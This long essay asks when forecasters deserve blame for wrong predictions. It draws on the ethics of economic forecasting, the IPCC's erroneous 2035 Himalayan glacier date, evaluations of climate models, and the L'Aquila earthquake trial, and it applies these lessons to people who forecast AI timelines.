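
"My warning worked" is a convenient excuse for a failed forecast. The economists who predicted a recession for 2023 can't easily use it, since the Federal Reserve kept raising interest rates until that July, and a central bank that feared a recession above all would have stopped sooner. A forecaster who makes this claim should be able to say who acted on the warning, what they did and why it was enough. The claim is much stronger if the forecast stated in advance what action would prevent the outcome. Even if the warning worked, a forecaster who had no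 good grounds for it is to blame for the cost of the precautions.

### DeMartino's case for a professional ethic

George DeMartino of the University of Denver proposed the word "econogenic" for harm that comes from economists' work. He modeled it on "iatrogenic", the medical term for harm caused by treatment, including treatment that a good doctor gave carefully. In *Econogenic harm, economists, and the tragedy of economics*, DeMartino (2014) argues that economists do harm even when they do their jobs well, because nearly every policy that helps some people hurts others. He therefore rejects "first, do no harm" as a rule, since economists who followed it could never recommend anything.

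In *Professional Economic Ethics*, DeMartino (2012) argues that economists have duties to the people they affect, whether or not they acknowledge those duties, because they have so much influence and so little certainty. They have a near monopoly on knowledge that everybody's welfare depends on, and they hold powerful positions in governments, banks and international bodies. Their advice helps some people and harms others, and they can't know all its effects in advance. One of their duties is to be honest about how much they know, and DeMartino asks whether economists may exaggerate their expertise to bring about good policies. He thinks the profession may also have a duty to keep reminding the public of the limits of its knowledge when individual members oversell themselves.

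All four steps apply to people who forecast AI, some of whom also build it. The third applies less directly because a forecast is not a policy, but von der Leyen's speech showed how quickly a forecast can become one.

One objection is that a code of conduct would be naive, since it wouldn't stop anyone who meant to do wrong. Another is that enforcing it would require licences, which the economists who controlled them could use to shut out dissenters. DeMartino shares the worry about licences, so he wants a tradition of arguing about and teaching ethics, like the one in medicine, rather than a list of rules. This would avoid the need for licences, but it would also be much weaker than an enforceable code. Medical students learn ethics, but patients can also sue. Economists, as DeMartino says, have no legal liability for their mistakes, so a worker who lost money through a careless forecast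 would have nobody to complain to, even if the profession became more thoughtful.

Duckworth objects that the argument needs revising because responsibility for economic harm is shared. He draws on the philosopher Iris Young, who argued that people can be responsible for an injustice because they take part in the system that produces it, even if none of them individually caused it. This fits the missed recessions fairly well. It would be odd to blame one economist for a forecast that nearly all the others shared, but reasonable to ask all of them why they keep making similar forecasts.

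### What carries over to AI

AI forecasters can copy the Bank's methods for anything measured every year, such as test scores, revenue and the length of tasks that AI models can complete. They can check whether their forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and whether they beat a simple rule, such as continuing the latest trend. They can also rerun an old forecasting model with actual investment figures to see how much of an error came from the model itself. The *AI 2027* team did some of this when it graded its own predictions for 2025.

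Nordhaus's test is more useful still, because it doesn't require waiting for the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI later three times in a row before he moved it earlier. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence of slow adjustment, since random revisions would produce them a quarter of the time. But if hundreds of forecasters published every revision, anyone could check whether they were adjusting to new information too slowly, as economists do.

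Economists had 153 recessions to learn from, but forecasters of AGI can't build a similar record because AGI will arrive at most once. Good results on yearly questions may not help much either, as the follow-up to the existential risk tournament suggested. Even after decades of feedback, economists did not learn to foresee sudden breaks from the trend, which many AI forecasts are about.

AI forecasting also lacks equivalent institutions. The OBR has legal duties under an Act of Parliament, and the Bank has a governing body that could bring in an outsider to examine it. Nobody can order a review of a forecast that a chief executive makes on a podcast. Most people who publish dates for AGI have no legal duty to explain themselves, but neither did the Bloomberg economists who published a 100% chance of recession.

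## How climate scientists answer for their errors

Climate forecasts have an institution behind them, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for 194 governments. More than a thousand scientists write its reports as volunteers. When one report contained a badly wrong date, the Secretary-General of the United Nations and the panel's chair asked outsiders to investigate how the IPCC worked. Climate scientists have also compared temperature projections made since 1970 with the temperatures that followed. These comparisons are a better guide than economics to telling a bad model from a bad guess about what people will do.

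### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The IPCC's 2007 report included a 938-page volume on the effects of climate change. A paragraph in its chapter on Asia gave a "very high" likelihood that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the same rate. According to IOL's *We got it wrong, admit climate scientists*, that date was hundreds of years earlier than scientists' projections.

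*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) traces the claim that the Himalayan glaciers would vanish by 2035. The IPCC took the date from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which took it from a 1999 story in *New Scientist*. That story described an unpublished study that gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance. In its next sentence, the IPCC said the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, though the Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000. This seems to be a miscopied forecast for all the world's glaciers, which originally gave the date as 2350. To vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to melt 25 times as fast after 1999 as they had over the previous four decades.

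Outside experts and governments comment on IPCC drafts before publication, and some of them noticed the problem. The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review that the United Nations requested from national science academies, quotes their comments. The ecologist David Saltz pointed out that, according to the paragraph, the glaciers would disappear and yet still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The chapter's authors noted beside his comment, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the authors replied that they couldn't get hold of the papers. India's government objected to a "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary for policymakers and asked the authors to add a reference or delete it. The authors reworded the summary but left the date in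 the chapter.

Other IPCC authors could have corrected the mistake. RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, says another volume of the same report had a sound 45-page chapter on snow and ice, and that one of its authors, the glacier expert Georg Kaser, discovered the mistake first.

As far as anyone knows, the scientists who wrote the Asia chapter believed the date, and they stated it clearly. Their fault was relying on a third-hand source without checking it. They had some excuse, since they were unpaid, worked to a tight schedule and received more than 1,500 comments on the chapter. But only twelve of the comments were on that section of the second draft, and two of those should have stopped them.

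### Correcting the date and the procedures

On 20 January 2010 the IPCC (2010) admitted that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates" and regretted that the authors had not followed its procedures. The statement didn't mention 2035 or give a better date. MIT Technology Review's *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010) reported that Christopher Field, who by then led the IPCC's work on impacts, had to confirm which claim was wrong. The IPCC also used the statement to defend its broader conclusion that shrinking glaciers would reduce water supplies. That conclusion was sound, but a correction should make the mistake clear to people who relied on it.

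The InterAcademy Council judged the IPCC's process successful overall. It blamed the glacier error on the authors, who had not considered the comments carefully, and on the Review Editors, whose job was to make sure that they did. It also found that some authors had assigned "high confidence", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means about an 8 in 10 chance of being right, to statements so vague that they were almost impossible to refute. Forecasters who do this can look well calibrated while giving readers little information.

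Over the next two years the IPCC created an executive committee to act between its meetings, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, limited its leaders' terms and issued new guidance on uncertainty, but it rejected the reviewers' proposal to elect the head of its secretariat. In 2011 it adopted an error protocol. Anyone can report a mistake, and the secretariat has to log it and tell that person the result. If the original authors deny the mistake, experts who had no part in the chapter examine it. If the two sides can't agree, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", in which it describes the claim and states that the dispute is unresolved.

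The IPCC's error protocol (2011) covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had when they wrote. The IPCC leaves new knowledge for its next report. This sensibly separates errors from bad luck, and the rule existed before anyone knew which future errors it would excuse. But it does little for a reader who is still relying on an honest but outdated projection, because the next report may be several years away. AI forecasters can update a website in an afternoon, so they have less reason to make people wait.

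Even after the reforms, a document that the IPCC (2026) prepared for its March meeting lists the choice and responsibilities of Review Editors among the matters that still need attention.

### Wrong models and wrong inputs

A projection of global temperature combines a guess about future emissions with a model of how the climate responds to them. Climate scientists measure the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give the climate as "forcing", the change in the balance between the energy that the Earth receives and the energy it gives off. Roughly,

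$$\text{warming}=\text{forcing}\times\text{warming per unit of forcing}$$

A modeller can get the temperature wrong even if her physics is right, because people may emit less than she assumed. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore compared 17 projections published since 1970 with observations on both temperature and warming per unit of forcing.

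| Measure | Matched observations | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Warming per unit of forcing | 14 | 2 | 1 |

James Hansen of NASA published three scenarios in 1988, which featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress. The middle one, which he called "perhaps the most plausible", overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because it assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. That was mainly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons, a group of gases once common in refrigerators. His model produced roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing (1.54 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error, and a little over half of his overestimate came from his assumptions about emissions.

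A faulty model can also forecast temperatures accurately. Several models from the 1970s ignored the heat that oceans absorb, so they projected too much warming per unit of forcing. They also ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors roughly cancelled out, much as the errors in the Office for Budget Responsibility's borrowing forecast did.

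Hausfather and colleagues found that the models did not systematically predict too much or too little warming. The rise from 10 matches to 14 may overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because nobody knows past forcing exactly and the wider margins of error make a match easier. The average skill score was 0.69 on both measures, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. That is still a good record, especially as people thought in the early 1970s that the world had been cooling.

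Separating errors in a model from errors in its inputs excuses a forecaster only for inputs she presented as assumptions, as Hansen did by publishing three scenarios. It also helps with forecasts that change what they predict. If governments cut emissions in response to a projection, its temperatures will be wrong, but scientists can still test its physics. Similarly, if an AI forecaster assumed companies would triple their spending each year and they only doubled it, critics should check how much progress each dollar bought before they reject her model.

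In December 2025 Hausfather reported in Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* that models from around 2004 and 2011 match the warming since 1970 well but have underestimated recent warming, which has run at about 0.4°C per decade for 15 years. The newest models, from around 2020, overestimate the rate of warming since 1970 by about 23–25% but fit the last two decades better. Hausfather thinks it is too early to say which models are right, because natural swings such as El Niño probably explain part of the recent speed-up.

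The IPCC's latest report gave less weight to the hottest new models because they had overestimated past warming. Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that this may have been a mistake. They found that natural variability had held temperatures down between 1981 and 2014, the years scientists had used to grade the models (Aris, 2026, *The world is on track to warm 25% more*). They also checked the models against satellite measurements of the energy entering and leaving the atmosphere. Their best estimate of the short-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 2.25°C, compared with the IPCC's 1.8°C. Gergana Gyuleva says the result needs confirmation, and Drew Shindell of Duke University isn't yet convinced that the satellite test is a good yardstick. If the estimate holds up, the IPCC won't be able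 to blame its error on changed emissions, because its figure describes how the climate responds to a fixed amount of gas.

### Caution that is itself a bias

In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse, with Naomi Oreskes and two other colleagues, argued in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* that climate scientists tend to understate future climate change. Their best evidence was on sea level. The IPCC's central projection in 2001 was a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, while satellites measured more than 3. Its 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets because scientists didn't understand them well enough to give a figure.

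Brysse and her colleagues traced climate scientists' tendency to predict too little to habits that scientists admire in one another, such as restraint, scepticism and a distrust of emotion. A researcher who predicts a disaster that doesn't come looks like an alarmist, whereas one who predicts too little usually looks careful. Low forecasts about AI have also been seen as prudent.

Climate scientists seem to underestimate particular changes, especially in ice, where they know something could go badly but can't yet model it. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC projected in 1996 that the sea would rise by almost 8 centimetres in 30 years, and it rose by 9. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its other parts must have been slightly too high. But Hausfather and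 colleagues found no general underestimate of temperature, and the IPCC's date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers was far too early.

A low estimate of sea-level rise is cautious for a scientist who wants to avoid claiming more than she can prove, but not for an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall. The InterAcademy Council advised the IPCC to give probabilities only when there was enough evidence for them. That advice guards against invented precision, but it can make understatement worse. If ice sheets can only add to the total and a report leaves them out, many readers will treat their contribution as zero. The 2007 report disclosed the omission, but "18 to 59 centimetres" is much easier to remember than the note about ice. A rough, wide range that included the ice would have been more useful.

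### The argument from inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner made the classic argument that scientists have to weigh inductive risk, the harm that each kind of mistake would do:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
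4. How strong it should be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.

Rudner concluded that scientists have to make value judgements in doing science. He compared the hypothesis that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would want more evidence about the drug than about the buckles.

Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her examples, from research on dioxins, experts looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while counting them as healthy makes a missed danger more likely. Douglas also argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not stand in for evidence,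 a limit that people often forget.

In 1956, Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He thought they should instead report how probable hypotheses are and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that a scientist can't choose a standard of evidence that is right for everyone, because people will use the same hypothesis for different decisions.

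Suppose a precaution costs 10 and completely prevents a harm of 200. If the probability of the harm is $p$, the precaution is worth taking when

$$200p>10,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{10}{200}=5\%$$

A precaution that prevented only half the harm would be worth taking only if the probability of a flood were above 10%. Now suppose a second town faces the same flood, but its harm would be only 50. If its precaution prevents all of that harm, it should act only when the probability is above 20%. A forecaster who says 8% lets both towns choose correctly, since the first should act and the second should not. A forecaster who announces "prepare for a flood" or "there is no need to worry" makes the choice for both towns and gets it wrong for one.

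Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 8%, so she still has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that being 8% confident of something is not the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. He seems right about a person's own confidence, but published probabilities often come from models, and people make choices when they build those models.

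Eric Winsberg and Justin Biddle argued in 2010 that modellers' choices affect the probabilities they get from climate models, and that nobody can fully trace how, since many people have made those choices over decades. Modellers can't represent every cloud, so they choose simplifications, and they choose which results matter most to get right. A team that concentrates on global temperature may end up with a worse model of rainfall. In Gyuleva's work, grading models on the years 1981–2014 lowered the estimate of future warming, though nobody chose those years for that purpose. AI timelines also depend on such choices, since anyone who turns the six curves that titotal fitted to METR's data into a probability has to decide how much weight to give each.

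The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended Jeffrey's side by suggesting that scientists can hedge until their claims no longer depend on disputed choices, for instance by giving a range. This works when the range is narrow enough to guide a decision. If the forecaster puts the probability of a flood between 1% and 30%, the first town still doesn't know whether to act. Its council may then reasonably ask for her best guess, which will again depend on disputed choices.

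### Whether a forecaster may shade the number

Jeffrey's critics show that values can influence a probability without anyone intending it. This differs from a forecaster deliberately raising or lowering her number because of what she wants people to do. She might think the chance of the flood is 3% but publish 9% because she considers drowning much worse than wasted money. The first town, which already counts the harm as 200, sees that 9% is above its threshold and spends 10 to avoid an expected harm of 6. The harm has been counted twice, once in her number and once in the town's calculation.

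A climate scientist who exaggerates a small flood risk to correct for readers who ignore small probabilities will mislead those who overreact or respond sensibly, because no single number corrects for all of them. Once people learn that she triples her estimates, they will divide them by three, and they may do the same to a colleague who doesn't triple hers. Exaggerating also takes the decision away from the town, which will bear the consequences and should be free to decide that a new school is worth more than protection against a 3% chance of flooding.

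The same objections apply to deliberately understating a forecast, which is easier to excuse as restraint. A scientist who thinks the sea will probably rise by a metre, but publishes 60 centimetres to avoid being called an alarmist, has put her reputation ahead of the safety of people who live behind sea walls.

Public forecasters speak to many people over many years and need to be believed the next time. There may be emergencies in which one exaggerated warning would save many lives and the truth would not, but forecasters are seldom in that position for this reason. The glacier error was not deliberate, but it still gave critics a reason to doubt the rest of the IPCC's report. Public confidence in climate science fell in British and American polls around then, but critics were also drawing attention to emails taken from climate researchers, so nobody can say how much the glacier error contributed.

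A forecaster who cares about the stakes can state them openly. She can publish a 3% chance of a flood and say that she would build the wall anyway, because she puts the harm at 500, which lowers the threshold for building to 2%. The town may disagree with her about the 500, but it will still have her honest estimate of the flood risk.

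## The trial of the L'Aquila earthquake experts

In March 2009 the people of L'Aquila, a city of about 70,000 in central Italy, wanted to know whether months of small tremors meant that a large earthquake was coming. Nobody gave them a probability that they could use to decide what to do. An official told them on television that there was no danger, and six days later an earthquake killed 309 people. Italian courts then spent years deciding whether the official and six scientists were to blame for some of those deaths.

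### From the tremors to the earthquake

The tremors began in October 2008, and there were more than 100 in March 2009 alone. Walls cracked and schools often closed. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, added to the fear by announcing that a large earthquake was imminent. He based his predictions on changes in radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. At least two of his predictions were false alarms.

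On 30 March the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, and a tremor of about magnitude 4 struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's national Civil Protection Department, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible, and told her that her staff must never promise such a thing. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) quotes the call from the trial documents. Bertolaso said he would send the country's best earthquake scientists to L'Aquila as a "media move", "because we want to reassure and calm people". He told Stati the scientists would say that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and so the big one would never come.

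This theory does not survive a little arithmetic. Each step up in magnitude multiplies an earthquake's energy by about 32, or 10 to the power of 1.5. Seismologists put the L'Aquila earthquake at magnitude 6.3 and later revised it to 6.1. Even on the lower figure, the number of magnitude 4 tremors needed to release the same energy is

$$10^{1.5\times(6.1-4)}\approx 1{,}400$$

A hundred would have released about 7% of it, and L'Aquila had had one.

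The experts met on 31 March for an hour. Four of them belonged to the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Department. Two more scientists and the city's mayor joined them, as did Stati and Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. The scientists agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that small tremors were no sign of a large one. They thought a strong shock unlikely in the short term, though they could not rule it out. Franco Barberi, who nominally chaired the meeting, added that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and the only defence was stronger buildings. Stati ended the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would allow her to "reassure the public" at the press conference.

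A press conference followed the meeting, but local and national media broadcast an interview that De Bernardinis had recorded beforehand. *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori, 2019) includes a transcript; Dolce was one of the scientists on trial. De Bernardinis told people to stay alert and mentioned that strong earthquakes had struck the region centuries before. But he also said "there is not a danger", and that the scientific community kept confirming that the situation was favourable because of "a continuous discharge of energy". Viewers did not learn that he had said this before the experts met. Imperiale and Vanclay write that he advised people to drink a glass of wine rather than worry, but in the transcript the interviewer suggests the wine and De Bernardinis heartily agrees.

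Two more tremors shook the city before the earthquake struck at 3:32 am on 6 April, one of magnitude 3.9 about five hours earlier and one of magnitude 3.5 about three hours earlier. People in L'Aquila had traditionally left their houses after such tremors. In *Il terremoto dell'Aquila e il processo alla Commissione Grandi Rischi*, Ciccozzi (2014) summarises the evidence he gave at the trial as an anthropologist. He argues that the experts' reassurance led people to abandon this habit and so raised the number of deaths. Residents testified that they had changed their usual response to tremors because of what the commission had told them.

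### The charge and the convictions

The prosecutors charged the seven men with assessing the risk in an "approximate, generic and ineffective" way and with giving officials and residents "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information about the tremors (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). They did not accuse anybody of failing to predict the earthquake. They listed 37 people who died and five who were injured, and alleged that the experts' conduct alone had induced these people to stay indoors.

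The prosecutors were unfair to call the scientists contradictory for saying both that nobody can predict earthquakes and that a series of small ones is no precursor of a large one. Both statements can be true. But people can easily hear "we have no reason to expect a large earthquake" as "we have reason not to expect one", especially after six months of fear.

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven defendants of multiple manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that this was two years more than the prosecutors had requested. Billi also barred the defendants from public office for life and ordered compensation of about €8 million. He held them responsible for 29 deaths, fewer than the prosecutors had listed. He considered their guilt "particularly high" because they had taken part uncritically in Bertolaso's media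 operation.

It is difficult to prove that words kept somebody indoors, because nobody can observe what that person would have done without the interview. Crispi (2018), in *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, explains that Billi relied on a social science theory about how shared beliefs guide behaviour, whereas the appeal judges relied on common experience. Both courts concluded that official reassurance had led some of the victims to stay inside.

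### Why the courts cleared the scientists but not the official

The appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which it suspended. The judges differed from Billi on four points.

| Question | Trial judge, 2012 | Appeal judges, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an official meeting of the Commission? | Yes, with a duty to inform the public | No. It lacked the ten members required, and the scientists were only advising the Department |
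| What did the assessment have to cover? | Weak buildings and the people living in them, as well as the tremors | The tremors. Everyone at the meeting already knew about the buildings |
| How should a court judge the assessment? | By the legal duty of precaution and prevention | By the science of the time |
| Who answers for what the public heard? | All seven | The Department and De Bernardinis |

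The appeal judges cited testimony that in the previous 30 years only 0.1–0.3% of Italian series of tremors had come before an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more. They also found that researchers had not taken seriously the idea that small earthquakes can trigger larger ones until after the L'Aquila earthquake. De Bernardinis could not use this defence because he had reassured the public before he heard the experts and had gone further than they did. The Supreme Court upheld both decisions in November 2015. It ruled that the law required the scientists to give advice but did not specify how to assess a risk, so they only had to use the best science available, which they had done.

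Bertolaso stood trial separately. Prosecutors had twice asked to drop his case, but victims' families objected. The prosecutor general then took it over and asked for a three-year prison sentence. A judge acquitted him in September 2016 (AGI, 2016).

Victims' families have also lost in the civil courts. Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* reports that the appeal court confirmed a finding of "incautious conduct" by seven students who died, and cleared the Prime Minister's office of liability. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) reports that the judges found no proof that any expert except De Bernardinis had set out to calm people. The finding about the students is hard to reconcile with the criminal case. If the reassurance was strong enough to keep some people indoors, it seems harsh to call others careless for staying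 in.

### Whether the court put science on trial

The prosecutors did not accuse the experts of failing to predict the earthquake or of being uncertain. Many scientists nevertheless thought the trial punished their colleagues for being uncertain, and thousands signed petitions in protest. The press encouraged this view. *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (Mackinnon, 2014), an agency report, began by describing men who had faced jail "for failing to predict" the earthquake. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) called the case one of the most misunderstood developments in disaster research, which was true of the charge itself.

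The protesters had a better case about how the trial was argued. Di Bucci and colleagues report that lawyers asked most of the claimants' many expert witnesses whether the earthquake could have been predicted in any way. At the appeal, the prosecutor, Romolo Como, spoke in support of Giuliani. In *The L'Aquila trial*, Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues argue that the 2012 judgment misused scientific results by treating them as if they could have revealed an impending earthquake. The long legal process was itself a punishment for six men whom the courts eventually acquitted, and international bodies warned that it might deter scientists from advising governments.

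Di Bucci and colleagues go further and argue that asking for the risk at that particular moment is the same as asking for a prediction. That seems wrong, because the appeal judges' figure of 0.1–0.3% is an estimate of just such a risk. Suppose the chance of a disaster on the scale of L'Aquila's was 0.3%, which is generous because most earthquakes above magnitude 5 are much smaller. Since 309 people died in a city of 70,000, an average resident's risk of dying was roughly

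$$0.003\times\frac{309}{70{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{75{,}000}$$

Nobody would evacuate a city over a risk that small. But someone in a badly cracked house faced a risk many times higher, and would have lost only some sleep by spending a few hours outdoors after a tremor. With the figure and some advice about buildings, people in damaged houses could have gone outside while those in sound houses stayed in bed.

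On the opposite reading, the trial rightly tied responsibility to what the public was told. Etienne and Palermo (2012), in *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"*, describe the trial as a challenge to officials who play down dangers and face few consequences if they turn out to be wrong. This fits De Bernardinis well but the scientists less well, because the reassuring interview came before their meeting and they had not written it.

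The scientists had some part in the public reassurance, though. The appeal judges saw no proof that they knew anyone would make a public statement, but according to the minutes, Stati said in front of them that she was about to reassure the public. (The minutes date from the day of the earthquake, but an attendee told Imperiale and Vanclay that they matched what happened.) Barberi then sat at the press conference, and that evening he and Dolce each phoned Bertolaso to report that the meeting had gone as instructed. Como also pointed out that none of Barberi's colleagues replied when he asked them about the energy theory, according to the news report *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*.

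### Failing to predict and wrongly reassuring

American judges took a very different view of a wrong weather forecast in the First Circuit's *Brown v. United States* (1986). In November 1980, two lobster boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after the National Weather Service predicted good weather. The next day a storm with winds above 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet caught them at sea, and four men died. A weather buoy in the area had been sending unreliable wind readings since September, and the Weather Service had stopped using them without telling sailors. A trial judge found the government negligent for not repairing or replacing the buoy, and awarded the families $1.25 million, according to the writer Alfie Kohn.

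The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the award under the discretionary function exception, which bars suits against the government over choices that the law leaves to an agency's judgement. How much to spend on buoys and computers is such a choice, even if the agency makes it badly. The court called a weather forecast "a classic example of a prediction of indeterminate reliability" and feared unlimited claims if every failed forecast could lead to a trial. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987, and another appeals court later applied the same exception in a case about a missing riptide warning.

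The judges in *Brown* had doubts about the finding of negligence but assumed for the sake of argument that it was correct, so their ruling does not establish that forecasters are blameless when they are wrong. The ruling protects a government agency, so it would not help a private person or company that publishes forecasts about AI.

The judges drew a distinction between predictions and false statements about the present, which is also useful outside the law. The lobstermen had relied on a prediction. In an earlier case, the government had to pay because sailors had relied on its claim that a lighthouse was working when the light had gone out. De Bernardinis's statement was closer to the lighthouse case, because he told viewers what scientists were currently confirming, and the scientists who met that evening did not confirm it.

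Nobody could have predicted the L'Aquila earthquake, so nobody was at fault for failing to. But De Bernardinis also told people that there was no danger, which required evidence of safety that he didn't have. The same distinction applies to AI. An expert who says that nobody knows when AGI will arrive isn't reassuring anyone. If she adds that governments therefore needn't prepare for it, she is reassuring them, and not knowing the date doesn't justify that.

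### What the expert concluded and what the spokesman said

Shore (2012) argues in *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* that only the scientists could have corrected the message, and that they did not. Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that the acquittals were right and the science was correct, but that seismologists "need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated".

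Experts don't have time to correct every distortion of their work. But they have more responsibility to do so when they know that somebody is using their authority to calm or alarm people, those people are likely to act on it, and a short statement would fix the mistake. All of this was true in L'Aquila, at least for any expert who had seen the interview. In the six days before the earthquake, one of the scientists could have told a newspaper that small tremors do not make a large earthquake less likely.

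AI forecasters often face this. When newspapers misreported the dates in January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues publicly corrected them. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but published its own, different reasons, so Anthropic could not present the agreement as praise for its safeguards. An outside reviewer who let a company quote only the agreement would be lending the company their reputation, much as the scientists lent theirs to Bertolaso.

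The spokesman also has a duty to repeat only what the experts have concluded, including their doubts, and to make clear which opinions are his own. Ursula von der Leyen failed to do this when she said "we expect" and presented other people's forecasts of human-level AI as the Commission's.

### Legal guilt and moral fault

The courts had good reasons to acquit the scientists. Criminal law should not imprison people for breaking a duty that no rule had spelled out, or on weak proof that they knew what an official would say. But the acquittals don't settle whether the scientists behaved well. Imperiale and Vanclay accept the acquittals as a matter of Italian law but think the record suggests "callousness and sycophancy" in some of the scientists. The judge who acquitted Bertolaso also found no crime, but Bertolaso had still summoned scientists to L'Aquila to calm people before they had assessed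 anything.

A conviction can also overstate a fault, because it can depend on moral luck. If the tremors had died away without a major earthquake, nobody would have prosecuted De Bernardinis for the same interview.

The six scientists were charged jointly, but the evidence against them differs. Barberi and Dolce both reported to Bertolaso, and Barberi also raised the energy theory and attended the press conference. The case against the other four rests mostly on their silence, and it is weaker still for any of them who never saw the interview.

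## When a forecaster is to blame

The appeal judges in L'Aquila convicted Bernardo De Bernardinis and cleared six scientists. All seven had acted before the same earthquake, so the verdicts differed because of what each man had said and his grounds for saying it. AI forecasters can be compared in the same way, including those whose forecasts nobody can check yet.

### Eight forecasts side by side

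The table takes one forecast from each of five AI cases and one each from economics, climate science and earthquake advice.

| Forecast | Evidence | Sincerity | Wording | Interest | Reliance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton: stop training radiologists (2016) | Good on machines, poor on the job | Sincere | Clear, but retellings dropped the hedge | Nothing to sell to students | Perhaps some students | Full, but years later |
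| Musk: cars that drive themselves, usually within a year or so (2016–2026) | A trend that had already misled him | Nobody has shown otherwise | "Certain", "for sure" | Sold the cars, owned the shares | Buyers paid thousands of dollars | Admitted optimism, then gave new dates |
| *AI 2027* (2025) | Detailed, but largely judgement | Sincere | Most likely year in the title, doubt in a footnote | No product, but wanted readers | Unclear | Thorough, though the front page took seven months |
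| Anthropic: risk from its models is "low" (2026) | Too thin to rule out danger, in METR's view | Nobody has shown otherwise | Words, not numbers | Sells the models | Readers can check little of it | Let METR publish its criticism |
| Lighthill: little value in general-purpose AI research (1973) | Two months' reading | Believed it, but called a guided report independent | Clear | His client leaned towards his answer | Helped to justify cuts | None; stood by it in 1986 |
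| Bank of England: inflation of about 3% in late 2022 (2021) | As good as other forecasters' | Mostly; sometimes adjusted forecasts to send a message | A main path with a spread around it | Its own credibility | Anyone agreeing a wage | Outside review, then regular reports on errors |
| IPCC: Himalayan glaciers gone by 2035 (2007) | Third-hand and unchecked | Sincere | Clear, with "very high" likelihood | Almost none | Governments | Disowned the paragraph after almost three years, with no better date |
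| De Bernardinis: "there is not a danger" (2009) | None; he spoke before the experts met | Unknown | Clear | His department wanted calm | Residents stayed indoors | None before the earthquake |

Nobody has shown that any of these forecasters disbelieved what they published, so sincerity does little to distinguish them. Self-interest is also less useful for judging blame than one might expect. The people who wrote the IPCC's forecast were unpaid and gained nothing from predicting an early date for the glaciers' disappearance, yet their evidence was among the worst. Clear wording doesn't settle blame either, because it makes a forecast easier to check but also easier to act on.

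The cases differ most in evidence and correction. In most of them, taking enough care would also have required little effort. Hinton needed to talk to a radiologist, De Bernardinis needed to wait an hour, and *AI 2027* needed one more sentence on its front page. Musk's case is different because adding three years to his dates would have lost Tesla sales, though these were sales to people who might not have bought the option if they had known how long they would wait. Only the Bank of England had no easy remedy, since outside economists did no better.

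Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 forecasting experts for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* and sorted the harms forecasts cause into four types. The AI examples in the last column are invented.

| Type of harm | An example from the study | A parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended, from an inaccurate forecast | Aid goes to the wrong places in a crisis | Students avoid a job that survives |
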